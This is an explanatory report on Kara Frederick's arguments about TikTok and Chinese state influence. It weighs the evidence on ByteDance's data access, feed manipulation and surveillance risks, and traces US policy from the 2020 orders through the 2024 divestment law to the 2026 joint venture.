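# Kara Frederick on China, TikTok and U.S.-China Technology Competition

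## Who is Kara Frederick, and what is her case about?

Kara Frederick is an American technology policy analyst. She directed the Tech Policy Center at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, until January 2025, then joined the White House staff. She argues that Chinese ownership makes an app a security threat because the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) can access the owner's data and influence what users see. She therefore wanted the United States to ban TikTok. She also wants the United States to set the rules for artificial intelligence before China does.

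In March 2024 Frederick backed a House bill that left TikTok a way to stay in the country. She described it as a "clear choice" between cutting ties with the CCP and leaving. Her Heritage colleagues Smith and Harding (2024) quoted her in *Conservatives Have Been Warning About TikTok for Years* and insisted that the bill was not a blanket ban. But if TikTok's owner refuses to sell, the bill differs little from a ban in practice.

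### Career

Frederick came to technology through intelligence work. She studied foreign affairs and history at the University of Virginia and war studies at King's College London, and spent six years as a counterterrorism analyst at the Department of Defense. During that time she deployed to Afghanistan three times in support of special operations forces. She also briefed the assistant secretary of defense who oversees special operations, and was a liaison to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. She then became a senior intelligence analyst for Naval Special Warfare Command, the Navy's special operations branch.

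She then moved to Facebook, where she helped create and lead its counterterrorism analysis program and headed the regional intelligence team at its California headquarters. This part of her career is the most relevant to TikTok because she worked inside a company that collects enormous amounts of user data. But her job was in security, and nothing in her biography suggests that she worked on the software that decides what users see.

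Frederick went from Facebook to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that specializes in defense and foreign policy. She worked there on data privacy, digital surveillance and "high-tech illiberalism", roughly the use of technology for authoritarian ends, and made her first public arguments about TikTok during this period. Smith and Harding present her "60 Minutes" interview, which they date to December 2020, as part of Heritage's long record of warnings about the app, and they give her Heritage title when they quote it, but she had not yet joined Heritage at that time. If their date is right, she formed her view of TikTok before she worked for a conservative institution and did not adopt it from Heritage.

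The Heritage Foundation (2021) announced on April 15 of that year that it had hired her as a research fellow for technology. It linked the appointment to concerns about censorship by large American technology companies and Chinese "cyber aggression", both of which recur in her later work. It is less clear when she became director. ProPublica's *Kara Frederick*, which draws on her official disclosure form, lists her as "director" for the whole period from May 2021 to January 2025, but in April 2021 the technology center had another director, Lora Ries. Frederick certainly held the title by March 2023. Alongside her think tank work, she lectured for two years at George Washington University and became a fellow of the National Security Institute at George Mason University. She has testified on technology before both chambers of Congress.

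### In the White House

In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration picked her as senior policy adviser to the deputy chief of staff for policy, then Stephen Miller. In its annual staff report to Congress, accurate as of July 1, the White House (2025) confirmed the post and listed her rank as special assistant to the president, the lowest of three ranks of presidential aide, below assistant and deputy assistant. The post is a staff job, with no agency to run and no authority to make decisions about TikTok or exports to China.

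Her superior has since changed. On November 6, 2026, the president announced that Miller would become chief of staff (Williams, 2026, *Who is Stephen Miller, Trump's incoming White House chief of staff?*). Caleb Orr now holds Miller's old position. Frederick appears to have stayed on under Orr as of December 2026, working on national security, although the firmest evidence for her post is still the July 2025 list.

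There is no known article, speech or interview by her on China or AI since January 2025, so her known arguments all predate the job. This is weak evidence that she has kept silent, and her private advice can't be inferred from it. If the administration's policy matches something she wrote at Heritage, that alone doesn't show that she caused it.

### TikTok, its feed and its owner

TikTok is a phone app for short videos. ByteDance, a Beijing company, built it and runs a separate app, Douyin, for users in China. In March 2023 TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the app had more than a billion monthly users worldwide, including over 150 million in the United States, and that close to 5 million American businesses used it to find customers (*TikTok*, 2023, the printed hearing record). Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, put the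 American audience lower, at more than 130 million a month, and said it included two-thirds of the country's teenagers. On either figure, more than a third of Americans used the app.

Much of that popularity comes from the feed. Older social networks mainly showed people posts from accounts they followed. TikTok opens on its "For You" page, where software called a recommendation algorithm chooses which videos each user sees.

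The app plays a video and records whether the user watches to the end, replays it, likes it, shares it, or swipes it away after a second. The software combines this history with information about the videos, such as their captions and sounds, to estimate how strongly she will respond to each of many candidates. It then plays clips that score well and uses her reaction to each one in the next estimate. Even a user who follows nobody and never types a word gets a personal feed, because the time she spends on each clip reveals a good deal about her.

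Members of Congress described the same mechanism in harsher terms. Pallone called the algorithm addictive and said it could predict "with uncanny accuracy" what would keep people scrolling. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's Republican chair, told Chew it was a tool for capturing children's attention. Both were speaking as critics, not giving a technical account. Pallone also made much the same complaint about social media companies in general, which is fair because Instagram and YouTube rank videos in broadly similar ways.

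Such a feed depends on a detailed record of each person's behavior, and whoever controls the software can promote or bury a subject without the audience noticing. Both are true of American platforms too. In TikTok's case, Frederick objects to who holds the record and controls the software, so her argument depends on TikTok's link to ByteDance and ByteDance's link to the CCP.

The first link was clear when Frederick wrote her main texts, because ByteDance owned TikTok outright throughout that period. Chew, who ran the app, is from Singapore, but he worked for a Beijing parent company, and Rodgers told him that the two firms were "one and the same". A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's U.S. operations or have the app barred from the U.S. market. Frederick's descriptions of who controls TikTok therefore apply to the company between 2020 and 2024, before that sale.

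### Her main texts and appearances

The dates from 2022 onward come mostly from her former Heritage Foundation staff page, *Kara Frederick*, and the National Security Institute's list of her media work, *Kara Frederick in the News*.

- **August 2020:** an article, from her time at CNAS, on how the government should respond to TikTok.
- **December 2020:** the "60 Minutes" interview, on foreign governments combining TikTok's data with other datasets.
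- **October 27, 2022:** *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, a Heritage report on American technology companies and national security.
- **March 22, 2023:** *TikTok Generation: A CCP Official in Every Pocket*, the Heritage report that sets out her threat case.
- **August 22, 2023:** a Fox Business item in which she calls TikTok's national security implications "grave".
- **October 9, 2023:** *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, a Fox News article that Heritage republished two days later.
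- **March 5 to 14, 2024:** statements and interviews in support of the House bill on TikTok, including the "clear choice" statement of March 13.
- **April 17, 2024:** House testimony on data privacy and children's safety on social media.
- **April 26, 2024:** a Fox News interview on how seriously China takes AI.
- **May 30, 2024:** a Fox Business interview in support of President Biden's rejection of a deal with TikTok.

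China takes up less of her output than this selection suggests. The National Security Institute's list has 45 entries from 2022 to 2024, and 15 have TikTok, ByteDance or China in the title. Seven of those 15 date from March 2024, when the House passed its TikTok bill by 352 votes to 65. Most of the other entries cover domestic disputes, including censorship on American platforms, sexual deepfakes, privacy law and the effect of social media on children. Frederick persistently opposed Silicon Valley as well as ByteDance, so her campaign against TikTok would be hard to read as a favor to its American competitors.

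Heritage published her report on March 22, 2023, and the next day the House Committee on Energy and Commerce held its hearing with Chew, where he gave his user figures. The committee entered the report in the record by unanimous consent. It fills fifteen printed pages there, next to press investigations by BuzzFeed News and Forbes into ByteDance's handling of American data.

Unanimous consent means only that no member objected to the printing. The committee admitted opposing material on the same terms, including the statement *The Government Hasn't Justified a TikTok Ban* from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The entry is therefore good evidence that lawmakers had Frederick's report in front of them, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Rodgers called for a ban in her opening statement. Pallone agreed with much of what she said about the danger, but he pressed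 for a privacy law that would bind every platform, including American ones.

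## What danger does she see in TikTok, and how strong is the evidence?

*TikTok Generation* (Frederick, 2023) argues that Chinese law and party officials give the CCP a hold over ByteDance, whose staff in China can open Americans' data. It adds that the CCP could combine that data with records Chinese hackers have already stolen, and could use the recommendation algorithm to influence what Americans watch. Reporters have documented that employees accessed the data, and the company has admitted part of this. Frederick infers the CCP's use of TikTok mostly from what the party can do and how it treats people in China.

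### The CCP's hold over ByteDance

Her legal argument starts from Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". *TikTok: Hate the Game, Not the Player* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, explains how other articles make this duty enforceable. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand help, Article 10 lets them operate abroad, and Article 28 exposes people who refuse to the risk of detention or prosecution. The lab, which studies online influence campaigns, thinks Washington's focus on TikTok is misguided, but it agrees with Frederick that the Chinese government has a unique power to compel companies based in China. ByteDance's co-founder Zhang Yiming once had to apologize publicly for violating "socialist core values" because another of its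 apps, Toutiao, had not policed content strictly enough.

TikTok's chief executive replied that the law does not apply to his company. Chew (2023), in *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, said that TikTok was an American company under American law, had never received a Chinese request for U.S. user data and would refuse one. Frederick had anticipated this answer a day earlier in a podcast interview with Aschieris (2023), *TikTok's 'National Security Threat Is So Grave,' Tech Policy Expert Says*, where she said that Beijing could go through ByteDance. Her argument is stronger, since a subsidiary's promise doesn't bind its parent.

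TikTok's own reading of Chinese law also supports her case. The company gave a legal assessment to the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), its lead privacy regulator in the European Union, and identified several Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law, that differ materially from European standards. But TikTok maintains that these laws don't apply to data that staff in China only view remotely.

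The corporate ties are weaker evidence. In April 2021 the Chinese government bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and put an official named Wu Shugang in one of its three board seats. Frederick states this accurately, but the stake is in the subsidiary, not in ByteDance itself or TikTok. Chew could therefore truthfully say that global investors owned about 60 percent of the parent company, founders and employees owned the rest, and no state body owned a share.

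Frederick also cites a 2020 Justice Department filing about a CCP committee inside ByteDance, and a Forbes count of more than 300 employees whose LinkedIn profiles showed ties to Chinese state media. The filing was one side's argument in a lawsuit, and the employees reported those ties themselves. Her case depends little on either, because the intelligence law would bind ByteDance even if the state owned no shares in the company and had no allies on its staff.

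### Access from China

Her best evidence is that ByteDance's own engineers in China repeatedly accessed American users' data over at least four months in 2021 and 2022. BuzzFeed News reported this in June 2022, based on leaked audio from 80 internal TikTok meetings. The data included birthdays and phone numbers that were not public. In one recording, an outside auditor said he felt there was "some backdoor to access user data in almost all of" the company's internal tools. Frederick concludes that TikTok appears to have engineered this access deliberately. But the auditor was giving an impression, and careless permissions in the tools would explain the access equally well.

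She also cites a former employee's claim, passed on by Senator Josh Hawley, that colleagues could switch between Chinese and American data "like a light switch". The claim is second-hand and anonymous, though it fits the recordings.

The tracking of journalists is more serious. Forbes reported in 2022 that ByteDance employees had looked up the TikTok data of reporters who had written critically about the company. They used IP addresses, which give a rough location, to check whether the reporters had been near staff who might be leaking. Frederick writes that employees in China approved the operation, called Project Raven, and that ByteDance admitted it had monitored at least two journalists. Chew told Congress that the employees responsible had left and that their "misguided" attempt to find the leaker had failed.

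Nobody disputes that company employees used the app to spy on Americans. Their motive was to protect the company, and there is no public sign that the Chinese state was involved, but what they did is close to what Frederick feared the CCP would do.

TikTok's remedy was Project Texas, a plan to keep American data in the United States, controlled by an American-led team. By March 2023, Chew said, the company had spent about $1.5 billion on it. A new subsidiary with nearly 1,500 employees controlled access to the data. Oracle, an American cloud company, stored the data and hosted the recommendation system for American users, and it had begun inspecting the source code. Since January, only approved staff of the subsidiary had been able to open newly collected protected data, with exceptions for purposes such as legal compliance. But TikTok had only just begun deleting older data from other servers.

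Frederick called the plan "absolutely not enough". She said TikTok had already promised that data stored in the United States and Singapore was safe from staff in China, and that this had proved false. This is a good reason for distrust, but it isn't a criticism of the new design. Her only specific complaint was that ByteDance would keep the source code in Beijing, a position it reportedly took during talks over a sale in 2020.

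A European case has since tested a similar promise. TikTok stored European users' data outside China, but staff in China could read it remotely. In May 2025 the Irish commission ruled that this access involved unlawful data transfers, because TikTok had not shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. It fined the company €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for not properly telling users about them. The violations ran from July 2020 to May 2023, and thousands of employees in China had access, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*.

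TikTok had also told the inquiry throughout that it stored no European data on servers in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had found some there two months earlier, and said it had since deleted the data.

In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the findings on appeal but set aside the corrective orders, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *The TikTok Decision* (2026). The court set aside the orders because the commission had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and had not explained why the company's newer European safeguards made no difference. The transfers can therefore continue while the commission reconsiders, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*.

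The commission did not find that Chinese authorities had obtained any of the data. It didn't have to, because European law makes the company prove the data is safe. When the High Court earlier let the transfers continue during the appeal, it called the risk to consumers limited and temporary, RTÉ reported. The case also concerns Europeans, whose data was outside Project Texas. But it does support Frederick on one important point, that a server's location is a poor guide to who can read the data on it. By March 2026 neither side disputed in court that staff in China could still open some European users' data, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026).

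### How much does TikTok collect?

Frederick grants that many American companies also exploit their users' data, but she presents TikTok as the worst offender. She relies on a score from Internet 2.0, a cybersecurity company whose Malcore software gave TikTok 63.1 "out of 100" in February 2023, against an average of 28.8 for the apps it tested.

Malcore takes apart the Android version of an app and adds up points for what it finds, according to Internet 2.0's *Transparency on Malcore Mobile Algorithm*. Each tracker, which is code that gathers information about the user, adds 2.5 points, as does each "token", which the company doesn't define. A permission that Android classes as dangerous adds 0.25, and a suspicious one adds 0.075. Each code-quality warning adds 0.15 or 0.05. The formula doesn't cap the total at 100, so TikTok's score of 63.1 isn't a percentage.

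NoypiGeeks, a Philippine technology site, listed the 2023 results by app, and Internet 2.0's *2024 Social Media & Communication Apps* (2024) gives the results for the following year.

| App | 2023 score | 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 63.1 | 60 |
| VKontakte (Russian) | 62.7 | 56 |
| Instagram | 34.55 | 47 |
| WeChat (Chinese) | 27.8 | 28 |
| Facebook | 16.55 | 17 |
| Average of apps tested | 28.8 | 28.96 |

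TikTok had nine trackers in 2023, which added 22.5 points to its score. VKontakte had 13 and the messaging app Viber had 11, so trackers alone did not put TikTok first. Permissions can't account for the remaining 40.6 points, since that would take more than 160 dangerous permissions. Much of the score must come from tokens or from warnings about the code, and the warnings reflect the quality of the code more than the data the app collects about its users.

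WeChat's scores are a greater problem for Frederick's use of the number. WeChat is a Chinese app subject to the same intelligence law, yet it scored below average, and its 2024 score was within a point of that of Signal, a private messaging app. Malcore's score therefore doesn't measure exposure to the CCP.

TikTok objected that the weights were arbitrary and that Internet 2.0 had wrongly identified three software kits in the app. Removing three trackers would lower the score to 55.6, below VKontakte's but still almost twice the average. The complaint about the weights is stronger. Internet 2.0 itself says that a conclusive assessment would require manually reviewing the code and observing the app as it runs.

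Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the traffic TikTok sent. It found no sign that the app took contact lists, files or location coordinates without permission, and judged its data collection typical of the industry. Chew cited the group's finding that the app contacted no servers in China, but Internet 2.0 reported in 2022 that it connected to infrastructure there. Neither finding settles whether people in Beijing can access the data, because traffic from a phone doesn't show who opens the data later.

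Frederick has better examples of bad conduct than the score. The Wall Street Journal found in 2020 that TikTok had used an Android loophole for at least 15 months to record MAC addresses, which identify individual devices, and had hidden this with an extra layer of encryption. The app also read the clipboard on Apple devices for a time, which could have exposed copied passwords.

Her main reply to the comparison with American companies is that the United States has independent courts, a free press and an engaged public that can hold companies and the government to account, while China has nothing remotely comparable. This argument doesn't depend on who collects more data. An American company can fight a government demand in court, and reporters can expose the company if it gives in. ByteDance has no such protection against an intelligence agency in Beijing. American journalists did expose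 Project Raven, so TikTok has faced outside scrutiny too, but only after the spying had happened.

### Joining TikTok data to stolen records

Frederick's most distinctive argument is about data integration, which means combining separate datasets about the same people to learn what no single dataset shows. She names several data thefts that have been linked to China, including those from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, and the hotel chain Marriott.

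Suppose a federal employee has TikTok on her own phone. (Congress barred it from federal devices in late 2022.) The OPM hack, detected in 2014, gives a Chinese analyst her Social Security number, home address and family contacts. The Marriott records, from a hack in 2018, show that she used to stay in the same town several times a year and who stayed with her. But both files are old, so he can't use them to find out where she is today.

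TikTok data could fill that gap if he can find her account. A phone number or email address that also appears in a stolen file would identify her. Otherwise, he could look for a phone that stays at her home address overnight. If that phone still appears in the town with the Marriott hotel, he knows that her trips continue and when she is away. Her viewing history might suggest a worry about debt or illness, which he could check against records from the hacks of Equifax, a credit bureau, and Anthem, a health insurer. Together, these details would give him material for blackmail or recruitment. One analyst could do this by hand for one person, but Frederick argues that AI can sort through such records for huge numbers of people and flag the unusual cases.

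Location is the weakest part of this scenario. Frederick lists GPS positions among the data TikTok collects, citing its January 2023 privacy policy. Chew testified that current versions of the app did not collect precise or approximate GPS information from American users. Internet 2.0's *Why your personal TikTok data is so valuable to Chinese spies* (2023) disputes TikTok's account and points to code that can collect latitude and longitude, but an app may contain code that it never runs on American phones. With only IP addresses, the analyst could still match the employee by phone number and could probably place her in a city, but would struggle to identify her house. Project Raven used IP addresses and failed to find its leaker.

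There is no public evidence that China has done this with TikTok data. Frederick cites a police system in Xinjiang that combines residents' biometric and behavioral records, and 2020 reports that China had compiled dossiers on prominent people in the United States and allied countries. Both are reasonable evidence of intent and skill, but she doesn't claim that either involved TikTok. She mostly writes that the CCP "could" combine the data, but she also calls it "naive" to believe that the party hasn't exploited its power over the app. Her only evidence for that stronger claim is the party's authoritarian record.

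The Atlantic Council lab found no public evidence of systematic use by the state. It does report one direct allegation, from former ByteDance executive Yintao Yu, that CCP officials used the company's data in 2018 to identify and locate protesters in Hong Kong, and that a "backdoor channel" also gave them data on American users. If true, this would confirm much of what Frederick suspected, but it is one former executive's claim.

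The lab's main objection is that China didn't need TikTok to get data on Americans. Data brokers could then legally sell detailed profiles of Americans, compiled from phones, credit cards, loyalty programs and public records. One broker, Acxiom, advertised 11,000 data points per consumer. The New York Times obtained a location dataset with more than 50 billion pings from the phones of more than 12 million Americans. An analyst could use a file like that to follow the federal employee without any data from TikTok.

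Frederick's point about courts and the press does little to answer this objection, because a court can't punish a lawful sale. The objection means that removing TikTok would leave most of this danger in place, but it doesn't make TikTok safe. ByteDance's records are continually updated and, unlike a location file, include what holds each user's attention.

### Influence over the feed

Frederick worries even more about TikTok's power over information than about its data. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who regularly got news on TikTok rose from 3 percent in 2020 to 10 percent in 2022, and reached 26 percent among those under 30.

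She has solid evidence of past censorship. Leaked documents showed that TikTok restricted videos about Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence and other subjects the CCP dislikes. But in 2023 she wrote that TikTok still "censors" such material, citing sources from 2019 and 2020.

Her other examples are less direct. Former employees alleged that ByteDance promoted pro-China stories on TopBuzz, a different app that it no longer runs. The Chinese government asked TikTok in 2020 to set up a covert propaganda account, but Frederick doesn't say that the company complied. Chinese state media accounts attacked American politicians, mostly Republicans, before the 2022 midterm elections, but they could have done so on any platform that let them post.

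The practice called "heating" is more relevant to ownership. Forbes reported in January 2023 that TikTok staff could pick a video and make it go viral, regardless of how the algorithm would have ranked it. FBI Director Christopher Wray had said in December 2022 that the Chinese government had the "ability to control the recommendation algorithm". Neither the report nor Wray's statement shows that the CCP ever chose what Americans saw.

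Such manipulation would be hard to detect. Every user has a different feed, and TikTok gave outside researchers no access to its data until February 2023. The lack of proof is therefore only mildly reassuring.

In December 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute at Rutgers University tried to get around this by comparing hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. Tags on subjects that China censors, such as Tibet and the Hong Kong protests, were disproportionately rare on TikTok. TikTok answered that about a third of the videos people watch there have no hashtags, and that Instagram is older and has had more time to accumulate posts. The study also counted only what was on each platform, not what the algorithm recommended. Either suppression or users seldom posting about those subjects would produce such a gap.

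Frederick also told Aschieris that the harm to children may matter most. She cited journalists who opened accounts posing as 13- and 14-year-olds and received videos about self-harm within five minutes and about eating disorders within eight. The results are a reason to worry about TikTok, but they are not evidence of a Chinese plan, and she acknowledged that many other platforms have the same problem.

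China also runs influence campaigns on American platforms, so it does not need TikTok for them. The lab counts far more of these campaigns on Facebook and X than on TikTok, and in August 2023 Meta removed a network of Chinese accounts that it called the largest covert campaign it knew of. But on Facebook the Chinese operators had to use fake accounts and hide from Meta, which caught them. If Beijing pressured ByteDance, ByteDance could change how TikTok ranks videos, and users would be relying on ByteDance to report the change.

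## Why did she want a ban, and what did the government do instead?

Frederick wanted a ban because she didn't trust any safeguard that left ByteDance in charge of TikTok. Congress instead passed a law banning TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. President Trump repeatedly put off enforcing that law. In September 2025 he approved a deal that goes further than the safeguards she rejected in 2023 but leaves ByteDance with 19.9 percent of a new American company, which licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm.

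### From a framework to a ban

Frederick did not ask for a ban in August 2020, just after Trump issued executive orders against TikTok and WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payments app. In *Beyond TikTok*, Frederick and her CNAS colleagues Estep and Lamberth (2020) called his goal worthy but his approach "fitful". They thought that orders against one company at a time looked improvised and might make people suspect an election motive. The orders also left businesses unsure about matters such as what would happen to the stakes that WeChat's owner, Tencent, held in companies such as Spotify.

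They wanted the president to set out a "country-neutral" risk framework before issuing any more orders against Chinese companies. Officials would judge a foreign-owned app by its home country's legal system, the data it collected, its American audience and its security, and the framework would set a specific response for each result. They expected that by the end of September either an American company would buy TikTok's operations or the government would ban the app, but they didn't argue for either outcome.

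By November 2022 Frederick was calling TikTok a "spy app" on Fox News, and the headline of NewsBusters' *Heritage's Kara Frederick* (2022) said she wanted it banned. Her March 2023 report called a wholesale ban "the only viable option" and treated the framework as a secondary measure for dealing with future apps like TikTok. She also wanted allied countries to ban the app eventually, and Apple and Google to remove it from their app stores while Congress debated.

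Her account of the threat had changed much less than her remedy. In 2020 she had already written that Chinese law gave Beijing leverage over ByteDance. In 2023 she told Aschieris that the danger had become "so immediate" that a ban could not wait for a framework, and she pointed to TikTok's enormous growth. Reports in 2022 that staff in China had opened American data gave her another reason, because they contradicted the company's assurances. Her move from CNAS to Heritage in the meantime may have influenced how far she was willing to go, but the new evidence is enough to explain the change.

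In March 2024 she backed a bill that allowed a sale of TikTok. She praised it on March 5 in The Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Tech Policy Expert Applauds New Policy Efforts to Thwart TikTok Threat* (2024) and urged the country to "immediately prohibit TikTok from operating". Eight days later, in The Heritage Foundation's *TikTok Has a Clear Choice* (2024), she called a sale a "clean divestment option" and took ByteDance's reluctance to sell as a sign of the CCP's control.

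These positions are compatible if she expected ByteDance to refuse to sell. But its reluctance is weak evidence of party control, since most companies would resist a forced sale of a business with more than 150 million users.

### Why the 2020 order failed

Trump based the 2020 TikTok order on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president impose sanctions in response to unusual foreign threats. The Berman Amendment to that law exempts "informational materials" such as films and photographs, because Congress wanted Americans to be able to receive them even from hostile countries like Cuba.

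TikTok sued, and a federal judge sided with the company, partly because of this exemption. Rubbert (2025), in *U.S. TikTok Ban*, explains that courts blocked the order mainly because it exceeded the president's powers under IEEPA. The courts acknowledged the free speech questions but did not base their rulings on them.

Frederick proposed narrowing the exemption to cover only materials "reasonably free from malign state actor links and influence". TikTok would fail that test because of its parent company, ByteDance, and the president could then use IEEPA against it. Congress could instead declare TikTok a threat under such influence, or pass one of several pending bills that got around the exemption.

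Her wording would cover much more than TikTok. It would include a film from a Cuban state studio, which has obvious links to a hostile government but is what the exemption was meant to protect. Another proposal, which she mentions only in a note, would have removed the protection from "sensitive personal data". That would have addressed her worry about data without affecting films, but it would not have addressed propaganda.

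### The risk framework

Frederick's 2023 version of the framework has four criteria. One of the responses is a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body that examines foreign investments for security risks.

| Criterion | Response if the risk is high | TikTok in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and growth of the American audience | None alone, but it informs the other three | More than 150 million users |
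| Security against hacking and intrusion | CFIUS review | CFIUS review open since 2019 |
| Data collection and control of information | IEEPA sanctions | Staff access to data, past censorship |
| Home country's data practices, human rights record and legal system | CFIUS review and Leahy Law restrictions | Parent company subject to China's intelligence law |

TikTok would score badly on at least three of these criteria, and probably on security too, given what the auditor said about its internal tools. But the framework's responses would have achieved little. CFIUS had already been reviewing the company for more than three years, and a court had blocked the use of IEEPA. Without a change to the Berman Amendment, another attempt to use IEEPA would have met the same legal obstacle.

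The Leahy Law is an odd choice because it bars American aid to foreign military and police units that commit gross human rights abuses, and ByteDance receives no such aid. Frederick doesn't explain how the law would restrict an app.

She describes the framework as a set of "if–then" rules, but it also doesn't specify how many users make an app risky or how bad its security must be, and she writes only that a high-risk finding would "likely" trigger a response. Officials would still have to decide case by case, which was her complaint about the 2020 orders.

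Most of the framework is country-neutral, because officials would ask the same questions about every foreign-owned app. Any country could pass or fail the test of its "governance atmosphere." Frederick explains in notes to the PDF edition published by The Heritage Foundation (2023) that this test covers whether companies can resist government demands, with help from independent courts and a free press.

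Apps from "adversary nations like Iran, North Korea, or Russia" would trigger action automatically, while an app from a friendly country would face action only if officials found a specific risk. Even a Russian puzzle game with few users and no data collection would face action. Frederick doesn't name China in that list, though her reasoning clearly covers it.

This rule has a reasonable defense. If the danger is that a government can compel a company, the company's good behavior so far offers little protection. Frederick compares the rule to the State Department's list of countries that violate religious freedom, which depends on what governments do. Still, she and her colleagues claimed in 2020 that one benefit of neutrality was that it would make it harder for Beijing to portray American measures as xenophobic. The automatic rule weakens that benefit.

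President Biden came closest to adopting the idea. In 2021 he withdrew Trump's orders against TikTok and WeChat and promised to examine foreign apps against set criteria. Frederick told Aschieris that this was generally a good idea, but she didn't think it was enough for TikTok.

### Data that other apps send

A ban on TikTok would not have stopped all American data from reaching ByteDance. Many websites and apps contain trackers that send data to TikTok, even about people who have never installed it. Frederick therefore asked Congress to pass a national data protection law that would prohibit apps from sending Americans' data to ByteDance and to any foreign company that later met the framework's high-risk criteria.

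She returned to the subject on April 17, 2024, before a House subcommittee that was considering the American Privacy Rights Act and several bills on children's safety. According to The Heritage Foundation's *ICYMI* (2024), she testified that a national framework would weaken companies' incentives to "blow past fines" and recruit children. Tiber Creek Group's *Legislative Solutions to Protect Kids Online and Ensure Americans' Data Privacy Rights* (2024) reports that she told members she wanted the strictest privacy settings by default and a right for individuals to sue companies, which she called critical for accountability.

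In an exchange about China, Representative Debbie Lesko said that some companies objected to limits on sharing data with their own subsidiaries. Frederick defended the limits, arguing that without them foreign adversaries would exploit the loophole. When another member asked who posed the greatest threat to American data, she named the CCP. David Brody, a civil rights lawyer on the same panel, suggested focusing on large technology companies and data brokers.

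Congress did not pass the privacy bill, but a week after the hearing it barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries. That law covers companies that trade in data they did not collect themselves, so it generally does not cover an app that passes its own users' data to ByteDance.

### The 2024 law and the free speech objection

Biden signed the divestment law on April 24, 2024. It did not depend on IEEPA, so the Berman exemption no longer mattered. The law prohibits app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining an app that a foreign adversary controls, and it names ByteDance and TikTok. Companies that broke it faced fines of $5,000 per user. Duffy pointed out in *Why the TikTok Ban Harms U.S. Interests at Home and Abroad* that, with 170 million users, this came to $850 billion for Oracle alone.

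TikTok could stay through a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine that no foreign adversary still controls the app and that the sale rules out any operational relationship with ByteDance. The two companies may not share data or work together on running the recommendation algorithm. Foreign adversaries may still hold a stake of less than 20 percent.

The law also lets the president designate other large apps controlled by companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. This is close to Frederick's automatic rule for adversary nations, but Congress did not adopt her criteria for apps from other countries. Duffy, a technology policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that the law's wording could cover Tencent, whose subsidiary makes the video game League of Legends.

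TikTok and ByteDance challenged the law under the First Amendment. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported them in a joint brief. The three groups argued that the law silenced speech before it occurred and that fear of Chinese views had motivated it. They said the government had to prove that nothing less restrictive would prevent serious, imminent harm.

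The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. It applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test that requires a law to serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary. Duffy explains that the justices treated the law as regulating who controls a company rather than what people say. They accepted the aim of stopping China from using ByteDance to "capture the personal data" of American users and did not rely on classified evidence.

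This ruling only partly supports Frederick's case, because she worried more about propaganda than about data, while the Court relied on concerns about data. A law openly aimed at pro-China videos would have been much harder to defend, because the government would have been objecting to what Americans watched. The outright ban she originally demanded might also have fared worse than the law, since it would have closed the app regardless of who owned it.

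Duffy accepted that China had real power over ByteDance, but argued that the government had shown the public nothing to prove the threat was more than theoretical. Members of Congress had seen more evidence. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *TikTok on the Clock* (2024) describes a classified hearing with intelligence officials on March 7, hours before the committee approved the bill unanimously. That hearing may explain the vote, but TikTok's users can't assess the evidence because they aren't allowed to see it.

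### A year of delays

The law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a viable sale was under way. Trump took office on January 20 and ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, as The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok's Journey to the West* recounts. He then repeatedly extended the delay.

App stores and hosting companies needed assurance that they would not face enormous fines. Attorney General Pam Bondi sent letters to Apple, Google and Oracle setting out a legal basis for not enforcing the law. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, argues that her theory would let a president nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever he found them inconvenient.

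Frederick was working in the White House by then and has made no known public comment on the delays or the later deal. The Heritage Foundation did comment on the delays, in *Heritage Reaffirms Support for Effort to Force Chinese Divestment from TikTok* (2025). Jeff Smith and Wesley Hodges, the acting director of her old center, wrote that TikTok could not survive without a "full, verifiable, enforceable divestment from Chinese entities". They did not criticize Trump for the extension, and they backed his use of tariffs to press Beijing to accept a sale.

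In September 2025 Trump signed an order declaring that a proposed joint venture would satisfy the law. The deal closed in January 2026, a year after the original deadline.

### The joint venture

*Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes the terms. The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, has a mostly American board. ByteDance owns 19.9 percent of it. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45 percent.

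Outlook Business reports that the three lead investors hold 15 percent each and that, together with other new investors, they own half of the company. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own another 30.1 percent. The office describes the venture as majority-owned by American investors, but without MGX the new investors hold at most 35 percent, so the American majority depends on counting some of ByteDance's existing backers.

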